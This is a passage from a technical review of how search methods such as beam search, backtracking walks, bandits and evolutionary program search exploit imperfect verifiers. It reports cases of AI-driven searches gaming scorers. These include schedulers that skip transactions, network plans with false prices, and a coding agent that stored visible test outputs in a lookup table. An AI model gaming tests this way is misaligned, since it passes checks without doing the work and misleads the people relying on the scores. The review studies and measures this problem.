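Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that a single sample answered correctly and a perplexity-guided beam of width 4 answered wrongly. The beam's wrong answers consistently had better scores than the correct ones. This is weak evidence of a blind spot, because any search that selects for high scores tends to return high-scoring answers, right or wrong. A more useful finding in practice is that the two best candidates in high-school biology scored within 0.1 of each other in 44% of selections, so the scores often gave little reason to prefer one over the other.

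### Small errors that add up

Even a verifier with small errors can distort a long output, because stepwise generation uses it at every step. In the three-letter example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a verifier that overrates strings ending in *a* by 10% leads to a surplus of *a*'s that becomes easier to notice as the string gets longer.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a verifier error of ε and strings of H letters, they prove that the distance is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it approaches its maximum of 1. With a 10% error, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.37 for 400 and 0.98 for 10,000. At 10,000 letters, counting the *a*'s would almost always distinguish the search's output from a fair sample of correct strings.

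The verifier never misjudges any string by more than 10%. The damage comes from applying the 10% bonus at every *a*, so the bonuses multiply along the string.

This happens because the verifier's values are inconsistent with each other. The value of a partial answer should equal the average value of its continuations, weighted by how likely the generator is to write them. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if a verifier's values satisfy this rule, even for the wrong reward, its errors do not grow with length. Verifiers trained separately on each partial answer are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

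### Backtracking

Their remedy is a random walk called VGB, which can erase its last step as well as add a new one. It generalizes a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling and approximate counting. Let V(y) be the verifier's value for a string y, and π(y) the probability that the generator's output begins with y. From y, the walk chooses between going back and extending the string, with weights

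$$V(y) \;\text{ for going back,}\qquad \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi(y)}\,V(y') \;\text{ for each extension } y'.$$

In the three-letter example, a walk at a string ending in *b* goes back 48.8% of the time. At a string ending in *a* it goes back 51.2% of the time, because the same inflated value that attracted the walk to the string also increases the weight on leaving it. (These figures leave out a rule that makes the walk stay where it is half the time, which the proofs need.)

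The two effects cancel exactly in the long run. If we multiply the weights at each string y by π(y), the link between y and any extension y' has the same weight in both directions, π(y')V(y'). In any such walk, the time spent at each point is proportional to the total weight of its links. A finished string y has only one link, back to the string it extends, so the time spent there is proportional to π(y)V(y). Errors on unfinished strings don't change these proportions.

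Backtracking stops errors from multiplying during generation, but it can't correct the verifier's errors on finished strings. If the verifier gives an exploit ten times its correct value, the walk will return that exploit at ten times the proper odds relative to correct answers, even after unlimited time.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore assume an exact final check for their main guarantee. If every intermediate value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the walk needs on the order of $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring logarithms, to come as close as desired to the right distribution of finished answers. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer, and repeating it until it stops at a finished one raises the total to order H³. A refinement reduces this to H². Stepwise sampling without backtracking needs only about H steps.

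They also prove a weaker result for verifiers that are accurate only on average and have no exact final check. In that case the walk still gives most good answers a reasonable share of the probability they should have, but the guaranteed running time grows with the fifth power of the length.

In experiments with learned verifiers, VGB came closer to the right distribution than stepwise sampling on the three-letter task, and its advantage grew with length. In a harder test, a small model had to complete strings of nested brackets of a kind rare in its training. None of the tested versions of stepwise best-of-N or rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety when given the same number of calls to the generator.

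When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct spread of lengths better than stepwise sampling did, with an error of 70 instead of 92 on the paper's measure. The two methods differed little in the types of objects used or the number of distinct tests. The main drawback of VGB was the extra computation it required.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies a later version of the idea to image generation and robot planning. The method moves back and forth between noisier and cleaner versions of an output, and its results kept improving with extra computation after one-way guidance had levelled off. Getting higher reward from the same computation is useful when the verifier is good, but a method that keeps raising the score also has more opportunity to exploit a bad verifier's errors.

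### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search also returns to branches it has left, but it looks for high-scoring answers instead of sampling from a distribution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared it with several other search methods on 23 sets of maths problems. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for maths, and the verifier was the matching process reward model.

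| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, ranked by final score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote of 8 samples | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

Monte Carlo tree search and beam search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated considerably more tokens. Greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring step each time, was significantly worse, and generating more candidates per step did not help. Best-first search, which always extends the unfinished solution with the highest score, did worst. At least one of the eight independent samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the generator often produced correct solutions that the verifier did not select.

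The verifier's scores were less reliable early in a solution, and their correlation with the correctness of the final answer rose from about 0.37 ten steps before the end to about 0.5 near the end. This is consistent with Monte Carlo tree search having the best average rank among the tree searches, since the version Cinquin and colleagues tested used only the scores of finished solutions. The searches also produced shorter final solutions than best-of-N. In Snell and colleagues' work, short solutions were a sign that the search was exploiting the verifier, but here accuracy hardly changed, so the searches may have found more direct solutions.

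Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Curse*, report much better results for search. With a general-purpose 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a process reward model, best-of-N scored 61.2% on MATH-500, Monte Carlo tree search 70.6% and beam search 72.6%. On GSM8K, they scored 86.8%, 94.8% and 94.6% respectively.

The generator's strength probably explains part of the difference. This model solved only 46.2% of MATH-500 problems in a single attempt, so it had more to gain from guidance. Similarly, the weakest of the three generators that Dalal and colleagues tested gained the most from the process reward model.

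Even for the weaker model, the accuracy of tree search levelled off as the number of solutions rose to 64, while coverage kept growing. Accuracy was highest when the search considered about five options at each point and went no more than three to five levels deep.

Li and colleagues blame rare mistakes, because for most questions the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples. They argue that reward models are trained on a limited range of mistakes and overrate unfamiliar ones, which a more varied search is more likely to produce. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when a generator makes many different mistakes, most wrong answers are rare. The highest-scoring one would then usually be rare even if the verifier scored them at random.

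Advice for practitioners reflects these mixed results. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends beam search for hard questions with small budgets, and Monte Carlo tree search only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) proposes a tree search that can backtrack but limits how many partial solutions it keeps at each depth.

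Most of this evidence comes from maths, where an answer key shows the true quality of each answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested beam search on open-ended questions, with a language model scoring each unfinished answer against a rubric. Results improved in every setting as the number of continuations per step rose from 4 to 20. But for one generator on science questions, the search did worse than writing an answer directly, especially at small budgets. Snell and colleagues found the opposite pattern, although 20 continuations is a small budget by their standards.

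### How often to call the verifier

Beam search checks a solution after every step, and best-of-N checks it only at the end. A search can also check every two or three steps, which gives verifier errors fewer chances to affect the solution than checking every step. With four candidates per choice in a ten-step solution, a search that checks every step can multiply an output's probability by at most 4¹⁰, or about a million. Checking every second step lowers that limit to 4⁵, or about a thousand.

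Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied the interval between verifier checks. Their search keeps the best candidates, extends each by a few steps without a check, and then branches again. More than half of the differences between a verifier's scores two steps apart were smaller than 1% of the score range, so many of the usual checks add little information.

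The best interval between verifier checks depended on the generator. On MATH-500, a strong 7-billion-parameter maths model did best with a check every three steps. It reached about 88% accuracy with roughly a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model did best with a check every two steps, and a gap of four steps was too long. A general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model needed a check at every step. Some of the savings in computation come from the design of the search, which discards weak candidates before extending the rest.

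Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks. On the still harder AIME competition problems, all three generators tended to do better with fewer checks when the budget was medium or large. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration is more useful on these problems, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable on them.

They also compared beam search with best-of-N at nearly equal computation, using the strong generator. With 64, 128 and 256 solutions, beam search scored 87.0%, 89.3% and 88.8%, while best-of-N scored 87.6%, 87.4% and 87.2%. Beam search trailed at the smallest budget and led at the two larger ones, the reverse of what Snell and colleagues found. The largest gap is only about ten questions out of 500, so this is weak evidence of a reversal, but the results don't suggest that beam search must lose its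 lead by a budget of 256.

Choosing the interval between checks on a separate set of 250 problems raised accuracy to 90.1% with 64 solutions, using about half as much computation as beam search. Fewer checks may have helped by saving computation for a wider search, or by exposing the search to fewer verifier errors. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and computation but did not count exploits, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

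## What do bandit methods do when the scores are biased?

Beam search gives every path it keeps the same number of continuations. Bandit methods divide the budget unevenly, using the scores so far to decide where the next sample goes. In the standard bandit problem, a player divides a limited number of tries among several options and learns an option's value only by trying it. For a language model, an option can be a prompt, a branch of a search tree or a draft to refine, and each try produces one new sample with a score.

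An upper-confidence rule works like the rule for choosing steps in Monte Carlo tree search. It adds a bonus for having had few samples to each option's average score, and samples the option with the highest total. A common form of the total is

$$\hat\mu_i + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average score of option i, $n_i$ is the number of samples it has had, t is the number of samples so far, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

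Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each option's value. It draws one number from each distribution and samples the option with the highest number. Successive halving gives every option the same number of samples, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats with the rest.

### Two branches of one problem

Suppose a search has 100 samples to divide between branches A and B. Drafts from A have an average true quality of 0.6 and an average verifier score of 0.6. Drafts from B have an average true quality of 0.3 but an average verifier score of 0.7. Within each branch, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

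With an even split, B has the higher average score 99.4% of the time, compared with 79% with five samples from each branch and 64% with one from each. A's average is higher only when noise puts it ahead, which happens less often with more samples because the noise averages out.

An upper-confidence rule also tends to choose B and spends most of the budget on it. If the average scores are exactly 0.6 and 0.7, the rule gives about 14 samples to A and 86 to B. At that point, the average score plus the confidence bonus is nearly equal for the two branches, at 0.6 + 0.16 for A and 0.7 + 0.07 for B. Successive halving would give each branch 25 samples, drop A in about 96% of runs, and give the other 50 samples to B.

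| | Even split | Upper-confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from A | 50 | 14 |
| Drafts from B | 50 | 86 |
| Average true quality of all drafts | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Chance that the highest-scoring draft comes from A | 22% | 4% |

The last row matters if the search returns its highest-scoring draft, as best-of-N does. An even split still returns a draft from A, the better branch, about a fifth of the time, because A has 50 chances to get a lucky score. The bandit removes most of those chances by drawing fewer drafts from A.

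With an accurate verifier, B's drafts would score 0.3 and the same rule would give B only about 3 of the 100 samples. If the verifier overrated them by 0.2, they would score 0.5 and B would get about 14. The usual measure of loss is *regret*, the total quality lost compared with always sampling the best option. Here regret is about 1 with no bias, 4 with a bias of 0.2, and 26 with a bias of 0.4. It jumps when the bias exceeds the true gap of 0.3, because the worse branch then scores higher.

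### What the theory guarantees

No rule that uses only the scores can solve this problem. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* by comparing two situations that produce identical scores but have different best options. In the example, B's drafts might be worth 0.3 and overrated, or worth 0.7 and scored correctly. Any rule will choose the wrong branch at least half the time in one of these situations, however many scores it uses.

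Statistical corrections for a judge's known biases don't avoid this limit. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that researchers cannot estimate from a judge's own data how strongly a feature of an answer biases the judge's scores, so the size of the correction comes from their prior assumptions. An exception is a judge's preference for the first or second answer in a pair, which researchers can measure by swapping the order.

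A guarantee is possible if the errors are small compared with the differences between options. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) define the effective gap between two options as the true gap minus the largest error in each that no amount of data could remove. If each branch's average score could be wrong by 0.1, the effective gap in the example would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A search could still identify A, but would need roughly nine times as many samples as with unbiased scores, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the scores could be wrong by 0.15 or more, no number of samples would be enough. An error that affects every option equally does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged.

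Research on corrupted bandits covers errors whose total size is limited. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) let an adversary alter the scores, as fake reviews or fraudulent clicks might. They define the corruption, C, as the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's score. Ordinary upper-confidence and elimination rules base most of their decisions on a few early scores, so a small amount of early corruption can make them abandon the best option.

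Lykouris and colleagues run several elimination procedures at different speeds. The slower ones receive only a small share of the corruption, and they can eliminate options from the faster ones. Regret then grows linearly with the total corruption C, which they prove is unavoidable for any method that performs near-optimally on clean scores. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduce the extra regret to the order of KC, where K is the number of options, using a method that never drops an option permanently.

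These guarantees are useful when someone soon fixes the fault, but a permanent blind spot makes C grow in proportion to the number of samples. If the verifier overrates B by 0.4 for ten rounds, C is 4, however long the search continues afterwards. If it overrates B by that much for all 100 rounds, C is 40 and KC is 80. The worst possible regret, from sampling B every time, is only 30, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

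Another line of research concerns searches that have too many options to try them all. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, describe each option by d features and assume that its value is within ε of a linear function of them. With k options and n samples, they bound the regret by a constant times

$$\sqrt{dn\ln(nk)} + \varepsilon n\sqrt{d}\,\ln n.$$

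The first term comes from noise, and its contribution per sample shrinks as n grows. The second term comes from the error in the linear formula and grows slightly faster than n, so more samples never remove it. It is proportional to ε, so doubling the error doubles it.

The factor of √d comes from judging most options without trying them. With 100 features, an ε of 0.01 and no noise, the method can find an option within about 0.30 of the best by trying only about 630, however many there are. Getting within a small multiple of 0.01 can require trying almost every option.

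In that problem the feedback is correct and only the formula is wrong, so trying an option reveals its value. With a biased verifier, even unlimited tries reveal only the biased score. If every option's average score is within ε of its true quality, the option with the highest average is at most 2ε worse than the best option, and the loss can be that large even when the averages are known exactly.

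### Dividing a budget across problems

Bandit methods can also treat each problem as an option and decide which one to work on next. Because the search returns an answer to every problem, a biased score on one cannot replace the answer to another. The method in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) generates a few answers to every remaining problem in each round. It stops working on a problem once its best score passes a threshold, and at the end it returns the highest-scoring answer to each.

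As in the version Bae studied, the scores affect only how many independent samples each problem gets. Suppose 100 problems share 1,600 samples, and 90 of them close after two samples each. The other ten then get 142 samples each, instead of the 16 they would get from an even split. If each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit, the expected number of exploits is 0.16 with either allocation.

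However, more exploits will now turn up on hard problems, where there are fewer correct answers to outscore them. The chance of drawing an exploit on each of those ten problems rises from 0.16% to 1.4%. Closing a problem early can lock in a wrong answer, but it can also stop the search before an exploit outscores a correct answer.

This method beat an equal division of the budget by up to 11.1 percentage points on MATH-500, 10.8 on AIME problems from 2025 and 11.2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Zuo and Zhu define success as a correct answer, not a high score from a reward model. But they assume the reward is sufficiently accurate, and their method can also use the true answers as its verifier, so these gains are little evidence of how it performs when scores are biased.

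### New drafts or refinements?

Adaptive branching tree search divides a budget among the branches of one problem, and a biased score can change which answer it selects. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree in which every point is a complete answer with a score. At the top, the search either writes a new draft or moves to an existing one. At a draft, it either writes a new refinement or moves to an earlier one and continues from there. It makes each choice by Thompson sampling.

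The difficulty is that an answer the model has not yet written has no score. One version of the method predicts a new draft's score by estimating how much drafts differ from each other and how much refinements of the same draft vary. Another pools the scores of all refinements and compares them with the scores of newly written answers. It can represent each pool by a Beta distribution whose parameters both start at 0.5. A score of r adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second.

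A bias affects this rule more as scores accumulate. Suppose fresh drafts are better but score 0.6 on average, while refinements score 0.7 because of a blind spot. The rule refines about two thirds of the time after ten scores of each kind, and about 93% of the time after a hundred of each.

On competitive programming problems, Misaki and colleagues guided the search by the share of public tests a program passed, but used separate, hidden tests to judge whether the final program was correct. With GPT-4o and a budget of 128 model calls, every version of their method solved more problems than repeated sampling did. With DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, the methods performed about equally well until around 64 calls, but beyond that the adaptive ones improved more.

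They also tried three Kaggle competitions, using part of the training data to guide the search and a hidden test set to judge the result. Both versions they tested beat repeated sampling on two competitions. On the third, one beat it and the other finished slightly behind.

These results are good evidence that feedback from imperfect tests can lead to more correct programs, because the hidden tests had no influence on the search. They don't show how often each method chose a program that passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones. The adaptive search could have returned more correct programs and more exploits, and fewer programs that failed both sets of tests.

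### More samples for the opening

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) also divides a budget unevenly within one answer, but it is not a bandit method because it fixes the division in advance. It writes an answer in blocks of equal length, samples versions of each block, and keeps the version that a process reward model scores highest. For example, it might sample four blocks six, three, two and one times instead of three times each.

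The front-loaded schedule did better than best-of-N in 31 of 32 comparisons across eight models and four datasets, with the same budget of N = 30. On school-level maths problems, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 54% to 77%. The exception was Pythia-6.9B, whose win rate on the same problems fell from 22% to 19%. The answers were judged by GPT-4.1, which is separate from the reward models that guided the search but is also a language model and may share some of their blind spots.

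Front-loading also reduces how far the search can exploit the reward model. By the factor-N bound, an even schedule of three samples for each of four blocks can make an output at most 3⁴ = 81 times as likely. The front-loaded schedule of six, three, two and one can make it at most 36 times as likely. This tighter limit probably doesn't explain the better results, because the reverse schedule has the same limit and did worse than the even one. Quamar and colleagues' explanation, that the opening of an answer matters most, fits all three results.

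### Adding a reliable check

A search can measure a verifier's bias if it can afford an occasional reliable check. Ao and colleagues have a language model score every output and ask people to review some of them. For each option, they estimate true quality as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} F_s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{A_s}{\pi_s}(Y_s-F_s),$$

where F is the model's score, Y is the reviewer's, A is 1 if a review took place and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the output had of getting a review. The first sum is the average score, and the second estimates how far it is from the truth.

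Ao and colleagues prove that if a search mainly reviews outputs with doubtful scores, a plain average of those reviews can stay wrong even with unlimited reviews. Their formula corrects for this by dividing by π, the output's chance of review, so an output that had a 10% chance counts ten times. Every output must have some chance of review, since the search would otherwise never find a bias among the outputs it had ruled out.

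In their example, a score costs one cent and a review costs 20 cents. In the two-branch problem, 100 scores in total and ten reviews of each branch would cost $5. The reviews would show that B's scores were about 0.4 too high and A's were about right. If the errors vary no more than the scores do, this would almost always be enough to put A ahead.

The generate-rank-verify method of Dughmi and colleagues applies a reliable check to the top-ranked samples until one passes. Even when higher-scoring samples are at least as likely to pass as lower-scoring ones, the method is guaranteed only to keep expected work within 154 times the minimum, but it did much better in experiments.

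The experiments used 27 competition maths problems and 83 programming problems for which at least one of 512 samples was correct. Generating and scoring a sample counted as one unit of work, and an exact check counted as ten. The best fixed plan, chosen with hindsight to solve every problem, needed 2.5 times as much work as the adaptive method on maths and 5.1 times as much on programming. With the same average amount of work as the adaptive method, a fixed plan succeeded in 74% of maths trials and 88% of programming trials.

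The maths scores were often misleading. On average, the reward model ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 60% of the time, compared with 87% for programming. On about 30% of the maths problems, it did no better than chance. The search still found a correct answer every time, but it needed an average of 155 checks per maths problem, compared with 61 per programming problem. The rarity of correct answers may explain some of that difference.

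The harm from a bad score is also limited, because a search can ignore the score and check every sample. This uses eleven units per sample. Any other search must, on average, generate at least as many samples to find a correct one, at one unit each, so ignoring the score never uses more than eleven times the minimum.

All of this depends on the final check being exact. In the experiments, it was an answer key for maths and a hidden test suite for programming. If the final check had a blind spot, the search would stop at the first exploit that passed, and a reward model with the same blind spot would score that exploit highly enough for it to be checked first.

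## Do evolutionary searches over programs find more exploits than sampling?

A bandit method uses scores to choose where to sample next. An evolutionary search also uses them to choose which programs the model edits, so the trick behind a high-scoring exploit can carry over into later programs.

The user supplies a scorer, a description of the task and a simple starting program. In each round, a language model edits a *parent*, usually a high-scoring program. The scorer then runs the edited program, which can become a parent in later rounds. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the search returns the program with the highest score.

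In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the evolved program is often itself a search procedure. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 67 mathematical problems, usually giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. One model call can therefore lead to tests of millions of constructions, so the number of calls greatly understates how much the system searches against the scorer. That search may still find a flaw too rare for the model to find directly.

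### How an exploit takes over the parent pool

Most of these systems are designed to keep one early success from dominating. OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, splits its programs into *islands* that evolve separately and occasionally copy their best programs to their neighbours. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) used five islands of up to five programs each, and chose parents from the top 20% of programs 70% of the time and from the rest otherwise.

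On an island of five programs, the top 20% is one program. An exploit that outscores every genuine program therefore becomes the parent of 70% of the island's new programs as soon as it appears. Suppose 80% of edits to an exploit produce another exploit, and each new exploit replaces the lowest-scoring genuine program. On average, the second exploit then appears in under two rounds, and exploits fill the island after about six, leaving the search no genuine program there to edit.

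Islands delay an exploit's spread but don't prevent it. In this setup, the search copied each island's top programs to the adjacent islands after every 50 new programs, so an exploit could reach all five islands in two rounds of copying. It would take over more slowly if most edits broke it, or if it scored only about as well as the genuine programs.

An exploit found by evolutionary search can become a parent and spread to later programs, which can't happen in parallel sampling. A comparison of the two methods therefore has to measure how soon each finds its first exploit separately from how many more follow.

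### Both kinds of search on the same scorers

The most direct comparison comes from Oved and colleagues, who used five tasks. Three involve computer systems: PRISM schedules requests to language models, Cloudcast plans how to send data across a network at low cost, and the third schedules database transactions. The two mathematical tasks are packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

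Three evolutionary systems ran on each task: OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents. Each system had 40 runs per task, with 200 programs per run, and there were 600 runs in all. For sampling, the same model that the evolutionary systems used, GPT-5 mini, wrote 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

At equal token budgets, sampling made about six attempts for every evolved program, because evolutionary prompts are much longer. The sampling pool covered only 28 to 48 million tokens per task, so the comparison uses about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, while sampling's had nearly levelled off.

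Before any audit, AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler scored 5.06 times as high as the best sampled one. The ratio was the same at equal numbers of programs and at equal tokens, because AdaEvolve found the exploit early and cheaply. The score was

$$\frac{10^6}{1+\text{makespan}},$$

where the makespan is the time the schedules take to finish. The test had three workloads of 100 transactions each. The best genuine program finished in 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload, finished in 46 units and scored 21,277. The scorer checked that the transactions in a schedule formed a valid ordering, but not that all 100 were there.

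Oved and colleagues corrected this by rerunning the leading programs and counting the transactions, using the same code for both kinds of search. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs placed every transaction.

The table shows how many evolutionary runs had an exploit as their best program, across all three systems.

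| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs | Effect of removing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules that skip transactions | 3 of 120 | Largest ratio falls from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that send no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their price | 2 of 113 | One ratio falls from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | Servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, since a check had already excluded them |
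| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

Rerunning a program does not catch every exploit. Cloudcast's simulator read each network link's price from the submitted plan instead of from the network, so a plan with false prices got the same low bill on every run. Oved and colleagues caught these plans only by comparing them with the real network.

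After the audit, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 system-task pairs when both used the same number of tokens. The other three pairs were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues attribute this larger lead to the problem allowing a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. Feedback helped most on a task whose scorer rejected every invalid answer, so the gain there did not come from exploiting the scorer.

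Feedback most clearly affected what happened after a run found an exploit. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked programs had different code but all used the same exploit, so an audit of the top fifty would have found no genuine scheduler.

### Two runs that changed a ranking

Oved and colleagues report in their companion paper that two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the program that schedules one transaction per workload. OpenEvolve's best program was less extreme. It dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two, and this raised its score to 4,973.

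Skipping more transactions generally shortens the schedule, so even a partial exploit of this blind spot improves the score. Feedback should therefore help a search find it. AdaEvolve reached its best expected score after only 40 of the 200 rounds, which is consistent with finding the exploit early, but it is unknown whether either run got there by dropping transactions a few at a time.

The two exploiting runs also changed which system seemed best. AdaEvolve runs averaged 4,766, ahead of 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last of the three. Someone who ran AdaEvolve once would have had a 5% chance of seeing the exploit, or 15% with three runs.

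### Did sampling find the same exploits?

Oved and colleagues don't report how many of the sampled programs were exploits, but their ratios give a good indication for transaction scheduling. If 21,277 was 5.06 times the best sampled score, that score was about 4,200, slightly below that of the best genuine evolved program. The 8,000 samples therefore almost certainly did not include the exploit that places 3 of 300 transactions. Some samples may have skipped a few transactions without scoring highly, but they can't have mattered much, because EvoX's ratio did not change when the audit covered both evolved and sampled programs.

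Evolution's three finds to sampling's none are weak evidence that evolution finds exploits sooner, because the three evolutionary systems together tested 24,000 programs on this task, three times as many as sampling did. If every program had the same chance of being the first exploit in its run or sample, all three finds would come from evolution 42% of the time. Evolution also used about 22 times as many tokens, and with equal chances per token, all three finds would come from evolution 87% of the time.

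None of the 8,000 samples contained an exploit, but the true rate for sampling could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,700, compared with about 1 in 8,000 for evolution. These counts are too small to show which method finds the exploit sooner. The 69 copies in one run are much stronger evidence that evolution produces more exploits once it has found one.

PRISM would be a better task than the transaction task for testing whether evolutionary search and sampling differ in how often they discover exploits, since an exploit was the best program in 22 of its evolutionary runs (18%). Feedback could have led to those exploits, or the model may often write the same trick without feedback. Counting the sampled PRISM programs that ignore most requests would help distinguish these explanations.

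Repeating the study with other models did not fill this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was run only on the two mathematical tasks, whose scorers accept nothing invalid. As before, evolution led sampling by less on circle packing (1% to 7%) than on Heilbronn (17% to 26%). Gemini 2.5 Flash was run on the three systems tasks. None of its 118 winning transaction schedulers skipped anything, though three of its winning Cloudcast programs misstated their price. The transaction exploit therefore depends on the model as well as on the search. After the same audit, evolution's average lead over sampling was 30% with Gemini, compared with 7% with GPT-5 mini.

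### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* covers much longer programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each of its 30 tasks has two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the search uses them as its score. The hidden tests combine the same features and add no new requirements. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups in a single query. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

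The study paired three coding agents with three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of programs and extends the most promising one. Linear repeatedly revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps the version with the highest visible score.

No strategy consistently had the smallest gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. With Codex, OpenAI's agent, AIDE had the best hidden-test results and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent running several other models, AIDE had the largest gap. *SpecBench* concludes that search strategy matters less than model strength.

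The typical gap grew in the later steps under AIDE and Linear but stayed fairly flat under Autoresearch. However, Autoresearch had the largest final gap with one of the agents, so neither result supports a simple rule that keeping the best-scoring program makes exploitation worse.

All three strategies build on earlier programs, and the study didn't test parallel sampling, so we can't tell whether independent attempts at the same cost would have had smaller gaps. They might not have, since a first draft could already pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones.

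Some of the gap between visible and hidden test scores arises without any search against the visible tests. *SpecBench* also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Nobody had optimized this compiler against the visible tests, so it could not have exploited them. AIDE's compilers had a median gap of 55 points. Search could explain much of the difference, but AIDE's compilers also came from different models working without supervision.

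The clearest exploit was another C compiler, written by Codex under AIDE. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but AIDE chose the lookup table. Best-of-N would have made the same choice if both programs had been among its samples. This case shows the harm of selecting by visible score, but not that feedback helped the agent come up with the lookup table.

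Adding tests that combine features did not reliably narrow the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. *SpecBench* suggests that better tests help when the agent could already write the right program but had no reason to, and do little when the program is too hard for it to write.

In an earlier study in the same paper, agents optimized code for 100 steps. On 43 tasks involving GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), the visible score measured only the kernel's speed, while the real goal was to train a whole model faster. At step 10, the share of tasks with a better visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement. By step 100, the gap had grown to 57.8 points.

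This growth is also weak evidence about feedback. If a useless edit had a 3% chance of appearing faster because of timing noise, at least one of ten independent edits would appear faster 26% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would appear faster 95% of the time. Some kernels may also have run faster in isolation without speeding up training much, which is a limitation of the score rather than an exploit.

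### What users of these systems found

Reports from AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve users show what kinds of scorer errors these searches exploit. The reports rarely include a comparison with sampling, so they are better evidence about scorers than about search methods.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited scorers that tested a condition only at separate points when it was supposed to hold over a whole range. For example, a function that should never be negative could pass every test and still dip below zero between the points.

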